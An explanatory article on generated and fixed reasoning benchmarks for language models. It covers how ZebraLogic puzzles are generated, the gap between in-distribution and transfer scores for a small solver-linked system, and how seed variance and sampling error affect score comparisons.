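# Generated and fixed benchmarks: what in-distribution and transfer scores show about reasoning in language models

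## What are generated and fixed benchmarks?

A benchmark is a set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what language models can do. A language model is a program, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. To test reasoning, researchers set problems that take several steps, such as school mathematics or logic puzzles. A *generated benchmark* uses a program to write new problems for every test, while a *fixed benchmark* gives every model the same set of problems, which is usually published.

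A program that writes test puzzles (a *generator*) can also write hundreds of thousands of training puzzles. Researchers can train a model on these, then test it on more puzzles from the same generator or on a fixed set that someone else compiled. The first test measures skill at that generator's puzzles. Researchers use the second to judge whether the skill carries over to anything else.

### How a generator makes a puzzle

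In a logic grid puzzle, or zebra puzzle, a few people live in a row of houses. Each house has one value for every attribute (a name, a drink, a pet), and no two houses share a value. The solver must use clues to work out which values belong to which house. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) describe a generator for these puzzles in *ZebraLogic*. They also show models a worked example with three houses and two attributes, small enough to trace by hand.

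The generator starts from the answer. It takes three names and three drinks and assigns them to houses at random:

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Arnold | Peter | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |

This is one of 36 possible arrangements, since the names can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways and so can the drinks. With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M arrangements.

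Next the program lists every true clue of the types it supports. One type places a value in a house ("Arnold is in the first house"). Others place two values in the same house or in different houses, or place one value directly left of another, somewhere to its left, next to it, or with one or two houses between them. Even this small grid yields several dozen true clues, far more than are needed to solve it.

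So the program starts deleting. It picks a clue at random, takes it out, and runs a SAT solver, a standard tool for finding assignments that satisfy logical conditions, to see whether the remaining clues still allow only one arrangement. If they do, the clue stays out. If a second arrangement now fits, the clue goes back in. The random choice favours the simplest types, so clues that just name a house tend to go early and the puzzle stays hard. Deletion ends when no further clue can go. In the example, three remain:

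1. Peter lives in House 2.
2. Arnold's house is immediately to the left of the water drinker's.
3. The water drinker's house is immediately to the left of the milk drinker's.

All three are necessary. Without the first, Peter and Eric could swap houses. Without the second, four arrangements would fit, and without the third, tea and milk could change places.

The program produces the wording by filling in templates, which are sentences with blanks for the values. It adds an opening that lists the houses and attributes, and instructions for laying out the answer. Because the program already has the solution, it can mark the answer without a human. It counts the puzzle as solved only if every cell in the model's grid matches the solution.

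Other generators take the steps in a different order. *The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) uses a generator that adds clues one at a time until only a single arrangement fits, then deletes the redundant clues.

All the random choices follow from one starting number, the *generation seed*. The same seed and settings always give the same puzzle. Another seed might put Eric in the first house, replace the drinks with pets, and leave four clues of other types. The programmer sets the rule that each value occurs once, the list of clue types, the sentence templates and the range of sizes, and these stay the same for every seed. Every ZebraLogic puzzle has two to six houses, numbered from left to right, and two to six attributes from a list of 25. A model trained on thousands of these puzzles will therefore have seen almost everything in the next one except its answer.

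The number of possible new answers also depends on the size of the puzzle. A grid of six houses and six attributes has about 1.4 × 10^17 arrangements, while a grid of two houses and two attributes has four.

### What the main fixed benchmarks contain

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems written by people, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Roughly 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing (1,319 exactly). Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. For example, one problem is to find how many sodas are left from three 12-packs after six people at a party have drunk various numbers of them. The team avoided problems that shared a sentence template or differed only in surface details, so that success on unseen problems would be more informative. A generator's problems, by contrast, all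 share templates. Human writers also make mistakes, and the team estimated that less than 2 percent of the problems contain serious errors.

MATH is harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the correct one, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Like any fixed benchmark, MATH cannot get harder as models improve. The models of 2021 scored at most 6.9 percent, and by 2026 Flamant and colleagues measured 81.6 percent for Qwen3-4B, a small openly available model.

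The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a yearly contest for strong school students that researchers also use to test language models. Each year has two papers of 15 questions, which makes a set of 30. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2024 AIME with GSM8K and MATH among "static" benchmarks, its term for fixed ones. MATH also includes older AIME questions, at its highest difficulty level.

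ZebraLogic, the fourth relevant fixed benchmark, has 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each of the 25 grid sizes from two by two to six by six, with an average of 10.4 clues per puzzle. Lin and colleagues made the puzzles with the generator described above, but the benchmark is fixed because they published one set of puzzles and every model since has been tested on that same set.

### Fresh or frozen, same source or different

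ZebraLogic shows that "generated versus fixed" conflates two questions, whose answers can occur in any combination. One is whether the test items are new for each evaluation or stay the same. The other is whether they come from the same source as the model's training data.

Flamant and colleagues tested two of the four combinations. They trained a system of two small language models, one of them connected to a logic solver, on puzzles from their own generator, then tested it on ZebraLogic and on GeneralZebra, a set of 1,000 new puzzles from the same generator. The GSM8K paper is the clearest example of testing on fixed items from the training source, because Cobbe and colleagues trained models on the benchmark's training problems and scored them on its test problems. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) cover the remaining combination in *REASONING GYM*. They wrote a library of puzzle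 generators and tested finished models from other developers on its puzzles.

| | Same source as the training data | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| **Fresh items** | GeneralZebra, for a system trained on puzzles from the same generator | Reasoning Gym puzzles, for finished models such as OpenAI's o3-mini |
| **Frozen items** | GSM8K test problems, for a model trained on GSM8K training problems | ZebraLogic, for the system trained on the GeneralZebra generator |

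GeneralZebra and ZebraLogic scores differ in both row and column of the table. The difference in column bears on whether a skill carries over. The difference in freshness matters mainly for contamination, which is the presence in training data of test problems or of material that reveals how to solve them.

A benchmark's column in the table depends on what the model was trained on. GSM8K moves to the right-hand column when the model has trained on Reasoning Gym's mathematics instead of GSM8K's own training problems. For commercial models, the right-hand column also relies on an assumption about their training data. As Chen and colleagues point out, many developers keep this data private, so outsiders can't check what o3-mini was trained on.

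Whether puzzles come from a "different source" is also a matter of degree. The first version of Flamant and colleagues' generator presented the people by name, while ZebraLogic presents numbered houses, and it had 19 clue types. Later versions adopted ZebraLogic's way of introducing the puzzle and added 11 clue types that ZebraLogic uses. The code was still their own, but the puzzles it generated were now much more similar to the test puzzles.

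### Scores, seeds and training

An *in-distribution score* is a model's accuracy on new problems from the same generator, with the same settings, as its training problems. A *transfer score* is its accuracy on problems that differ from the training problems in format, rules, difficulty or subject. Here, *format* means a problem's wording, layout and required form of answer, but not its underlying logic. The *gap* is the in-distribution score minus the transfer score, in percentage points. Because the settings must match for a score to be in-distribution, a model trained on three-house puzzles and tested on six-house puzzles gets a transfer score, even if the same program generated both sets.

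Both scores depend partly on chance, and papers use the word "seed" for several sources of it. The generation seed determines which problems appear. The *decoding seed* determines which answer a model gives when it picks its words at random from those it rates as likely, so the same model can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Reasoning Gym*, average over eight attempts per problem, which removes much of this variation. Cobbe and colleagues avoided it in their basic GSM8K tests by always taking the most likely next word. Their results still depended on the *training seed*, which determines random parts of training such as the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so they reported the average and spread of three runs.

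Much of the training on generated puzzles uses *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model samples answers to a problem, a program checks them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the correct ones more likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions, but the method needs many problems that a program can check, which a generator can supply. Fixed sets can also supply them, and one of the first RLVR collections drew on GSM8K and MATH. Flamant and colleagues instead trained their system mostly by having it imitate prepared examples.

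### From game levels to puzzle libraries

Testing on generated problems developed in video game research. In the 2010s, researchers trained game-playing programs, or agents, by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from the points it earns. They commonly tested an agent on the levels it had trained on. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) showed that such a test could reveal little about how an agent would perform on other levels. In a game based on *Zelda*, agents trained on a single hand-made level averaged 6.97 out of 8 points on that level, but scored around zero or below on the other four hand-made levels, roughly what random play earns.

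The same team then trained agents on levels from a generator and compared their in-distribution scores, on new levels from that generator, with their transfer scores, on hand-made levels. This was years before anyone made that comparison with language models. In most of the games, the agents coped with the new generated levels, but their results on hand-made levels varied. In *Frogs*, a version of *Frogger*, the best agents won 57 percent of the hardest generated levels and none of the hand-made ones. In *Solarfox*, they did about equally well on both. The team attributed the difference to how closely each generator's levels resembled what a human designer would make.

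CoinRun, a simple platform game, followed in December 2018. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built it to generate each level from one of 2^32 seeds. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested them on unseen ones. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on the unseen levels than on their training levels, and some difference remained even at 16,000. A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, and recommended training on 500 levels and testing on the generator's full range. Both benchmarks belong in the left-hand column of the table because they test whether an agent has learned a generator's levels in general or only the ones it trained on, and they include no levels from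 elsewhere.

Researchers used generators early on to make training material for language models. Alongside MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues released about five million exercises generated by 100 hand-written scripts, each of which covered a topic such as eigenvalues or conic sections. They trained models on these exercises, then tested them on MATH's fixed set of competition problems.

Reasoning Gym, released in May 2025, combines the two lines of work. Stojanovski and colleagues cite Procgen as the source of the procedural idea. Their library has more than 100 tasks in areas including algebra, geometry, graphs, logic and games. Each task has a generator and a program that checks answers, and users can set its difficulty (the number of points in a graph, for example), structure and style of presentation. The researchers used the library both to test finished models and to train small ones by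 RLVR. Because users can change so many settings, the benchmark's name alone does not identify which test was run. On the multilingual version, Dobler and colleagues found that a model's average score could differ by as much as 31 percentage points between the original default settings and a harder configuration.

That version appeared in March 2026 and covers 94 of the tasks in 14 languages. The team translated the templates instead of individual problems, so one generation seed yields the same problem in every language, with different wording but the same logic. They dropped ten tasks that depend on English, such as changing one word into another a letter at a time. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 54.2 percent in English, 50.9 percent in German and 40.9 percent in Swahili on the same problems. Native speakers had checked the German templates but not the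 Swahili ones, so some of the drop in Swahili may come from poor translation.

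## What happens when one system is scored on both kinds of test?

Flamant and colleagues reported that their best system solved 93.2 percent of GeneralZebra, the fresh puzzles from their own generator, and 64.7 percent of ZebraLogic, the published set. An earlier version solved 96.1 percent of GeneralZebra and 4.1 percent of ZebraLogic. The team closed most of that gap by making their training puzzles more like ZebraLogic's. Their step-by-step results show how much a transfer score can depend on wording.

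### How the system solves a puzzle

The system joins two copies of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets). Both copies stay frozen, and training adjusts only a small interface between them, which has 21 million parameters.

One copy, the primary model, receives the puzzle and writes the answer. The other, the auxiliary model, never receives the puzzle's text, but has a connection to Z3, a logic solver, and instructions for a simple command language. The two models generate tokens (words or pieces of words) in parallel, one per step. At each step, the interface takes numbers from partway through the primary model's calculation, translates them, and mixes them into the auxiliary model's calculation. It then does the same in the other direction.

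Suppose one clue is "The person who has a cat is Eric." As the primary model restates the clue, the auxiliary model writes the command `@pet:cat=eric;`. If the dog owner lives directly left of the fondue lover, the command is `@pet:dog.house+1=@food:fondue.house;`. Once every clue has a command, the auxiliary model queries Z3 for the full solution. Z3's output appears in the auxiliary model's text, and the interface passes its content to the primary model, which writes it out as the answer.

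Z3 does the deduction, so the two models mainly have to translate each clue into the right command. Both scores therefore depend on how well the system interprets the wording of clues, probably more than they would for a model that solves the grid itself.

The training generator writes each clue twice, as a sentence and as a command, which gives both models text to imitate. It makes 10,000 new puzzles for each pass, so a system receives 200,000 puzzles over 20 passes and 400,000 over 40.

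### How the two tests differ

| | GeneralZebra | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The training generator | Another team's generator, one published set |
| Number of puzzles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Size | 2 to 6 people and 2 to 6 attributes, chosen at random | 2 to 6 houses and 2 to 6 attributes, 40 puzzles per size |
| Subject matter | 22 categories, including a ZebraLogic-style one | People in a row of numbered houses |
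| What the question asks for | One value (40 percent), several values (30 percent) or the full grid (30 percent) | The full grid |

The two tests cover the same puzzle sizes in nearly the same proportions, so size explains little of the difference in scores. The clues differ more. GeneralZebra has 30 clue types, two of them off by default. Some of the 30, such as "Alice's pet is a dog or a cat," have no counterpart in ZebraLogic. About half of GeneralZebra's attributes have an order, as house numbers do, and clues can compare people by any of these ordered attributes. In ZebraLogic, such clues always compare positions in the row of houses.

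The team marks full-grid answers on both tests by the same rule, which requires every cell to match apart from differences in capitalization and separators. But 70 percent of GeneralZebra questions ask for less than the full grid, and a system can get those right despite a mistake elsewhere in the grid, so GeneralZebra's scoring is more lenient in that respect.

The team did not reserve separate generation seeds for GeneralZebra. They relied on the enormous number of possible puzzles to make it very unlikely that a test puzzle had appeared in training.

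### The scores

| System | ZebraLogic (%) | GeneralZebra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone, with thinking | 37.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B alone, without thinking | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Joined system, no ZebraLogic-style clues in training, 20 passes | 10.3 | 81.1 |
| Joined system, ZebraLogic-style clues included, 20 passes | 48.3 | 87.0 |
| Joined system, only ZebraLogic-style clues, 20 passes | 45.3 | 8.0 |
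| Joined system, ZebraLogic-style clues included, 40 passes | 64.7 ± 6.7 | 93.2 ± 0.9 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations over five seeds. These are training seeds, because the team lists five training runs of about 55 hours each in its account of computing time. The scores vary much more between runs on ZebraLogic than on GeneralZebra.

Yang, Li and colleagues describe the "thinking" setting of the Qwen3 models in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). When it is on, the model writes out its reasoning in a separate block before answering; otherwise, the software inserts an empty block and the model answers directly. They also tested Qwen3-0.6B on ZebraLogic and got 30.3 percent with thinking and 4.2 percent without, while Flamant and colleagues got 37.5 and 4.9 percent. Both teams allowed answers of up to about 32,000 tokens. Differences in prompts or sampling settings, which a fixed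 set of questions doesn't specify, could account for the seven-point gap between the scores with thinking.

The limit on answer length can matter far more. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) capped answers at 4,096 tokens when they tested models on ZebraLogic without a solver. A thinking-only release of Qwen3-4B solved 27.5 percent of the puzzles overall and none of the larger ones. Yang and colleagues had measured 81.0 percent for the original Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, with a token limit eight times as high.

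### What changing the clues did

Clues with the same logic can be worded differently. Flamant and colleagues' generator produces sentences such as "Alice lives in house 2" and "The Norwegian is Alice." ZebraLogic's clues include "The one who only drinks water is Arnold" and "The photography enthusiast is not in the first house."

Without ZebraLogic-style clues in its training, the joined system solved 10.3 percent of ZebraLogic, well below what Qwen3-0.6B manages alone with thinking. Adding those clues raised the score by 38 points, to 48.3 percent, with the same models, interface and number of passes. The GeneralZebra score rose by only six points. The system could already solve logic grids when the clues came in a familiar form, as its 81.1 percent on GeneralZebra shows, but someone who saw only the 10.3 percent might conclude that it could not.

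The system trained only on ZebraLogic-style clues showed the opposite pattern. It scored 45.3 percent on ZebraLogic and 8.0 percent on GeneralZebra, although the same program had produced both its training puzzles and the GeneralZebra test. One possible reason is that many GeneralZebra questions require a single value, while ZebraLogic questions always require the full grid. But this can't explain the whole gap, because about 30 percent of GeneralZebra questions also require the full grid. Even if all the system's correct answers were to those questions, it solved only about 27 percent of them.

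Whether a test is in-distribution therefore depends on the training set. For the system trained only on ZebraLogic-style clues, GeneralZebra is a transfer test, and it is harder than ZebraLogic.

Flamant and colleagues report only one score for each of the three 20-pass systems. Training runs of their best system differed by several points on ZebraLogic, so the three-point gap between 48.3 and 45.3 may well be chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a 38-point gap.

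### How the team revised the generator

The 64.7 percent came after a series of revisions. The team changed only how the generator made training puzzles, and kept the models, the interface and the 40 passes the same.

| Version of the generator | ZebraLogic (%) | GeneralZebra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 clue types, people introduced by name | 4.1 | 96.1 |
| Layout brought into line with ZebraLogic | 20.5 | 91.3 |
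| 11 more clue types that ZebraLogic uses | 64.7 | 93.2 |

The first two versions had one training run each. ZebraLogic stayed the same, but GeneralZebra changed along with the generator, so its three scores come from three different tests. The drop from 96.1 to 91.3 therefore does not mean that the system became worse at the same puzzles.

The largest improvement came with the 11 added clue types. Many of these name neither person, as in "the person who drinks coffee lives next to the person who owns a cat." Together the 11 types make up about 35 percent of ZebraLogic's clues.

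That share is large enough to make the system fail most puzzles. ZebraLogic's puzzles need every clue, so a system that mistranslates or skips one usually leaves Z3 with the wrong set of possible grids. If 35 percent of clues belonged to the missing types and were scattered at random, only about 1 in 75 ten-clue puzzles would contain none of them (0.65^10 ≈ 0.013), compared with more than one in four three-clue puzzles. The real clues are not scattered so evenly, and the system did get some unfamiliar types right, but the calculation shows how a modest gap in the training material can produce a very low score.

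The 64.7 percent is only partly a transfer score, because the system had practised on the layout, clue types and style of wording of the ZebraLogic puzzles, though it never trained on the puzzles themselves. The first version's 4.1 percent is the closest result to a pure transfer score, but it mostly measures how the system handles an unfamiliar layout and clue types, since Z3 could have solved the grids given the right commands.

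### Why larger puzzles are harder

Accuracy on ZebraLogic falls as the puzzles grow. Lin and colleagues group them by the number of possible arrangements: small (fewer than a thousand), medium (up to a million), large (up to ten billion), and extra-large (more than ten billion). The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved in each group.

| System | Small | Medium | Large | Extra-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
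| Joined system with Z3, 40 passes | 82.8 | 70.4 | 55.7 | 36.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no solver | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, no solver | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Devstral Small 2 with an exact-cover solver | 97.5 | 99.6 | 97.5 | 96.5 |

On small puzzles, the joined system does about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two commercial models from 2024. On larger ones, the commercial models solve almost none, while the joined system declines more slowly, though it solves only 22 percent of the puzzles with six houses and six attributes. Its decline is uneven. It solves 93.5 percent of puzzles with three houses and three attributes, but 72.5 percent of those with three houses and two attributes, which have fewer possible arrangements.

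Because Z3 does the search, the number of arrangements is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Flamant and colleagues examined the 248 failures from one training run, which solved 75.2 percent of ZebraLogic. In 65 percent of the failures, the auxiliary model wrote a name or value that did not match those it had declared for the puzzle. In 24 percent, the text reached its length limit before the model had written commands for all the clues, mostly in puzzles with five or six people. In another 9 percent, the commands contradicted each other.

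Larger puzzles have more clues and more values, so there are more chances to make such a mistake. If a system translated each clue correctly 95 percent of the time, it would get every clue right in about 86 percent of three-clue puzzles, 60 percent of ten-clue puzzles and 36 percent of twenty-clue puzzles. When a score requires every cell to be correct, small error rates can therefore produce large differences in score between puzzle sizes.

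The results for Devstral Small 2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, fit this account. Skaisgiris and colleagues connected it to an exact-cover solver, which handles problems where each item must be used exactly once. The model translated the clues in ordinary text, with no additional training on puzzles. It solved 97.9 percent of ZebraLogic, and its accuracy hardly changed with puzzle size. The best score on the benchmark's official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7 percent, by OpenAI's o3-mini without a solver. A score of 64.7 percent is therefore modest by 2026 standards, though the models that achieved it are very small.

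### How the researchers interpret the results

Flamant and colleagues treat GeneralZebra as a measure of whether the interface has learned to coordinate the two models reliably, and ZebraLogic as a measure of transfer to a fixed benchmark with different formatting and categories. The description of ZebraLogic as different fits the first version of their generator better than the last, which includes ZebraLogic-style categories and clues.

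The team concludes from the 10.3 percent result that the auxiliary model relies heavily on memorized clue patterns. They attribute this more to the limits of Qwen3-0.6B than to the way the two copies are joined. As evidence, they gave Qwen3-0.6B written instructions for the command language and tested it on ZebraLogic with thinking on. It made no successful queries to Z3 in 1,000 puzzles. This shows that the model cannot learn the commands from instructions alone. The results do not show whether a larger pair of models would cope better with unfamiliar wording after the same training, because all the team's results on logic puzzles come from the 0.6-billion-parameter models.

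Skaisgiris and colleagues' results give this explanation some indirect support. Qwen3-4B, from the same family, solved 84.9 percent of ZebraLogic when it could write commands for the exact-cover solver and correct them after feedback, again without training on puzzles. But the prompt contained worked examples and described a command for each type of clue, so the researchers had also fitted this system to the puzzles, through instructions instead of training.

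Flamant and colleagues also tested unfamiliar names separately from unfamiliar clues, using one ZebraLogic puzzle. They replaced "Arnold" with "Annabelle", "pizza" with "fondue" and the "desert" smoothie with "Reese's cup". The system solved the puzzle, although none of the new words appeared in the training data. One puzzle is weak evidence that the system can handle unfamiliar names, particularly as mistaken names and values were the most common cause of failure on the unaltered benchmark.

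## Why do scores vary less on puzzles from the training generator?

Flamant and colleagues trained their best system five times. Its scores had a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) of 0.9 points on GeneralZebra and 6.7 points on ZebraLogic. They attribute the smaller figure to GeneralZebra being in-distribution. That is probably part of the explanation, but scores near 100 percent also have little room to vary on any test.

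### Where the spread comes from

When a team trains and tests a model twice, differences in the generation seed, the decoding seed and the training seed can each make the two scores differ. If these effects are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up.

A simple formula gives the noise that comes from drawing puzzles. If a model solves a share p of everything a generator can produce, its score on n randomly drawn puzzles has a standard deviation of

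√(p(1−p)/n)

This is the *sampling error*. It is largest when p is 50 percent and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 100 percent. Halving it takes four times as many puzzles. When the puzzles are fresh, the formula also covers the noise from sampling the model's answers, because p is then the chance of a correct answer to a random puzzle.

ZebraLogic uses the same puzzles in every run, so puzzle selection doesn't contribute to the differences between runs. Scores can still differ by chance, because sampled answers vary and two equally good models can fail on different puzzles. If chance affects each puzzle independently, these effects together cannot exceed the sampling error in the formula.

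| | GeneralZebra | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 93.2 | 64.7 |
| Sampling error for 1,000 puzzles (points) | 0.8 | at most 1.5 |
| Observed spread over five training runs (points) | 0.9 | 6.7 |
| Spread left after removing sampling error (points) | 0.4 | at least 6.5 |

The last row subtracts variances, so the ZebraLogic figure is √(6.7² − 1.5²) ≈ 6.5. Sampling error alone could produce nearly all the spread on GeneralZebra but very little of the spread on ZebraLogic, so the five trained systems must really differ in how well they solve ZebraLogic's puzzles.

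The same subtraction can show that models are more alike than their scores suggest. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports an experiment in which two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, were each trained 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. On one fixed test set, the smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation over all possible test items was only 0.21 points, so most of the apparent differences between runs came from the particular items in the test. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so its runs really did differ in accuracy, as the ZebraLogic runs do.

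With a generator, researchers can also measure the effect of the puzzle draw alone by keeping the same model and changing the generation seed. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) did this for defeasible reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. It tested eight existing models, none of them trained on the generator, on conversations from 20 generation seeds. Differences between models and test conditions accounted for nearly 95 percent of the variance in scores, and differences between draws for only about 5 percent. The first figure is high partly because the models differ greatly in strength. But scores also varied little across draws for most individual models, with a standard deviation of less than 4 percent of the model's average score for five of the eight.

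### Little room near 100 percent

A system that scores 93.2 percent can improve by at most 6.8 points, while one that scores 64.7 percent has room to rise or fall by 35 points. Statisticians often compare spreads at different score levels by converting percentages to *log-odds*, ln(p/(1−p)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, so a rise from 93.2 to 95.4 percent is about as large as a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

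Dividing a small spread by p(1−p) converts it approximately to log-odds. This gives 0.009/0.063 ≈ 0.14 for GeneralZebra and 0.067/0.228 ≈ 0.29 for ZebraLogic. The ZebraLogic spread is about seven times as large in percentage points, but only about twice as large in log-odds.

If the five systems had differed as much in log-odds on GeneralZebra as they did on ZebraLogic, their GeneralZebra scores would have had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, including sampling error. The limited room near 100 percent could therefore account for most of the drop from 6.7 points on ZebraLogic to 0.9 on GeneralZebra, leaving only the drop from 2.0 to 0.9 to explain.

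### How little five runs establish

Five runs are too few to confirm a difference that small. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the averages and the standard deviations, assuming scores from different runs are roughly normally distributed.

| | GeneralZebra | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (%) | 92.1 to 94.3 | 56.4 to 73.0 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 0.5 to 2.6 | 4.0 to 19.3 |

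The interval for an average is the observed average plus or minus 2.776 × s/√5, where s is the observed standard deviation and 2.776 comes from the *t* distribution for five runs. The interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.60s to 2.87s. Flamant and colleagues also give the ZebraLogic standard deviation as 6.0 in their breakdown by puzzle size. The two figures probably describe the same five scores, since dividing by five instead of four when calculating the variance turns 6.7 into 6.0.

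The intervals for the standard deviations do not overlap in percentage points, so the runs almost certainly vary more on ZebraLogic by that measure. Log-odds allow for the limited room near 100 percent, and on that scale the intervals are 0.09 to 0.41 and 0.18 to 0.84, which overlap considerably. These five runs therefore cannot show that the systems agree more closely on GeneralZebra after that adjustment, and the case for a second cause needs other evidence.

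### What training leaves open

Scores on a training generator's puzzles can be stable even when they are far from 100 percent and have plenty of room to vary. In *AdaC-GRPO*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an image-reading model to solve pictured Sudoku puzzles and tested it on 768 held-out puzzles from the same generator. Three training runs of their method averaged 58.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.34 points. Three runs of GRPO, a widely used RLVR method, averaged 41.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.91 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the 95 percent interval for the larger one reaches 5.7 points. Still, both observed spreads are below the 1.8 points of sampling error for 768 puzzles, which suggests that each method's runs mostly solved the same puzzles.

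Models trained on the same examples can score alike on familiar problems but very differently on others. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT 100 times on the same examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On held-out examples from the training benchmark, MNLI, every model scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. The models were also tested on HANS, which checks whether a model takes sentence structure into account. Some HANS items swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On these items, scores ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent.

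The models had apparently learned different methods. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful ones as using syntax, and the others as using something close to a "bag of words", which ignores word order. Both methods give the same answer on most MNLI examples, so training does little to favor one over the other. Some of the model's starting values and the order of the examples are set randomly, and these can determine which method it learns.

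D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The paper reports examples in medical imaging, genomics and language.

In logic puzzles, too, different learned rules can produce the same answers. Two systems can both translate "Alice is directly left of the dog owner" correctly when one has learned what "directly left of" means and the other has learned to put whichever name comes first on the left. If the training generator's templates always put the left-hand person first, the two systems will score equally on its puzzles, but their scores will differ on a benchmark with a different word order.

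Flamant and colleagues' results by puzzle size suggest that their five systems did learn different things. The table compares ZebraLogic puzzles with two and three attributes. Each entry covers 40 puzzles and gives the average and standard deviation over the five training runs.

| Houses | Two attributes (%) | Three attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.0 ± 9.3 | 94.5 ± 4.0 |
| 3 | 72.5 ± 20.1 | 93.5 ± 3.4 |
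| 4 | 65.5 ± 18.5 | 81.5 ± 3.4 |
| 5 | 72.5 ± 11.4 | 66.5 ± 8.5 |
| 6 | 67.0 ± 10.3 | 62.5 ± 7.1 |

The runs disagreed more on two-attribute puzzles at every number of houses. Sampling error for 40 puzzles is at most 7.9 points, so it can't explain spreads of 18.5 and 20.1. Scores also have less room to vary near 0 or 100 percent, but that can't explain the whole pattern, because with five and six houses the two-attribute averages are further from 50 percent and still have the larger spreads. Some runs seem to have learned to handle two-attribute puzzles much better than others, though individual figures from five runs are rough and the researchers do not say what makes these puzzles different.

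In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) isolated the effect of training randomness. They trained a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the training seed. They tested each model on the same questions and always took the most likely next word, so the scores could not vary because of question selection or answer sampling. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a range of 7.7 points. The team had spent weeks interpreting differences between training sets and methods that were all smaller than this range.

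The low-scoring run scored 35.6 percent on logic questions, against 56.2 and 54.0 percent in the other two runs, and left out the requested answer line in 41 percent of its responses, against 10 and 3 percent. But all three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical length of reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos note that the use of Greek was already at its maximum, so its stability is less informative than that of the length. Their results fit the idea that training fixes the behaviour its examples consistently demonstrate and leaves other behaviour free to vary.

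Training runs can also agree closely on outside benchmarks. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on general text, changing only the random starting values. On HellaSwag, a set of 10,042 questions about how everyday situations continue, the finished models averaged 70.1 percent. The standard deviation was 0.12 points, well below the sampling error of about 0.46 points for that many questions. The models were trained on 210 billion tokens of varied text, so everyday situations were hardly new to them. All ten also received the text in the same order, which removed one source of variation. Large differences between runs may therefore be more typical when models are trained on narrow material, such as one generator's puzzles, and then tested on something else.

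### How many training runs a comparison needs

Researchers often want to know whether one training method beats another. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of σ between training runs, the number of runs needed per method is approximately

n ≈ 2σ²(z_α + z_β)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the smallest true difference the researchers want to detect. The usual constants, z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84, give a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size Δ. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies the formula to a spread of 5 points, roughly the spread in Verma's own experiments. The second row of the table applies it to the ZebraLogic spread.

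| Spread between training runs | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 runs per method | 44 | 99 |
| 6.7 points | 29 | 79 | 177 |

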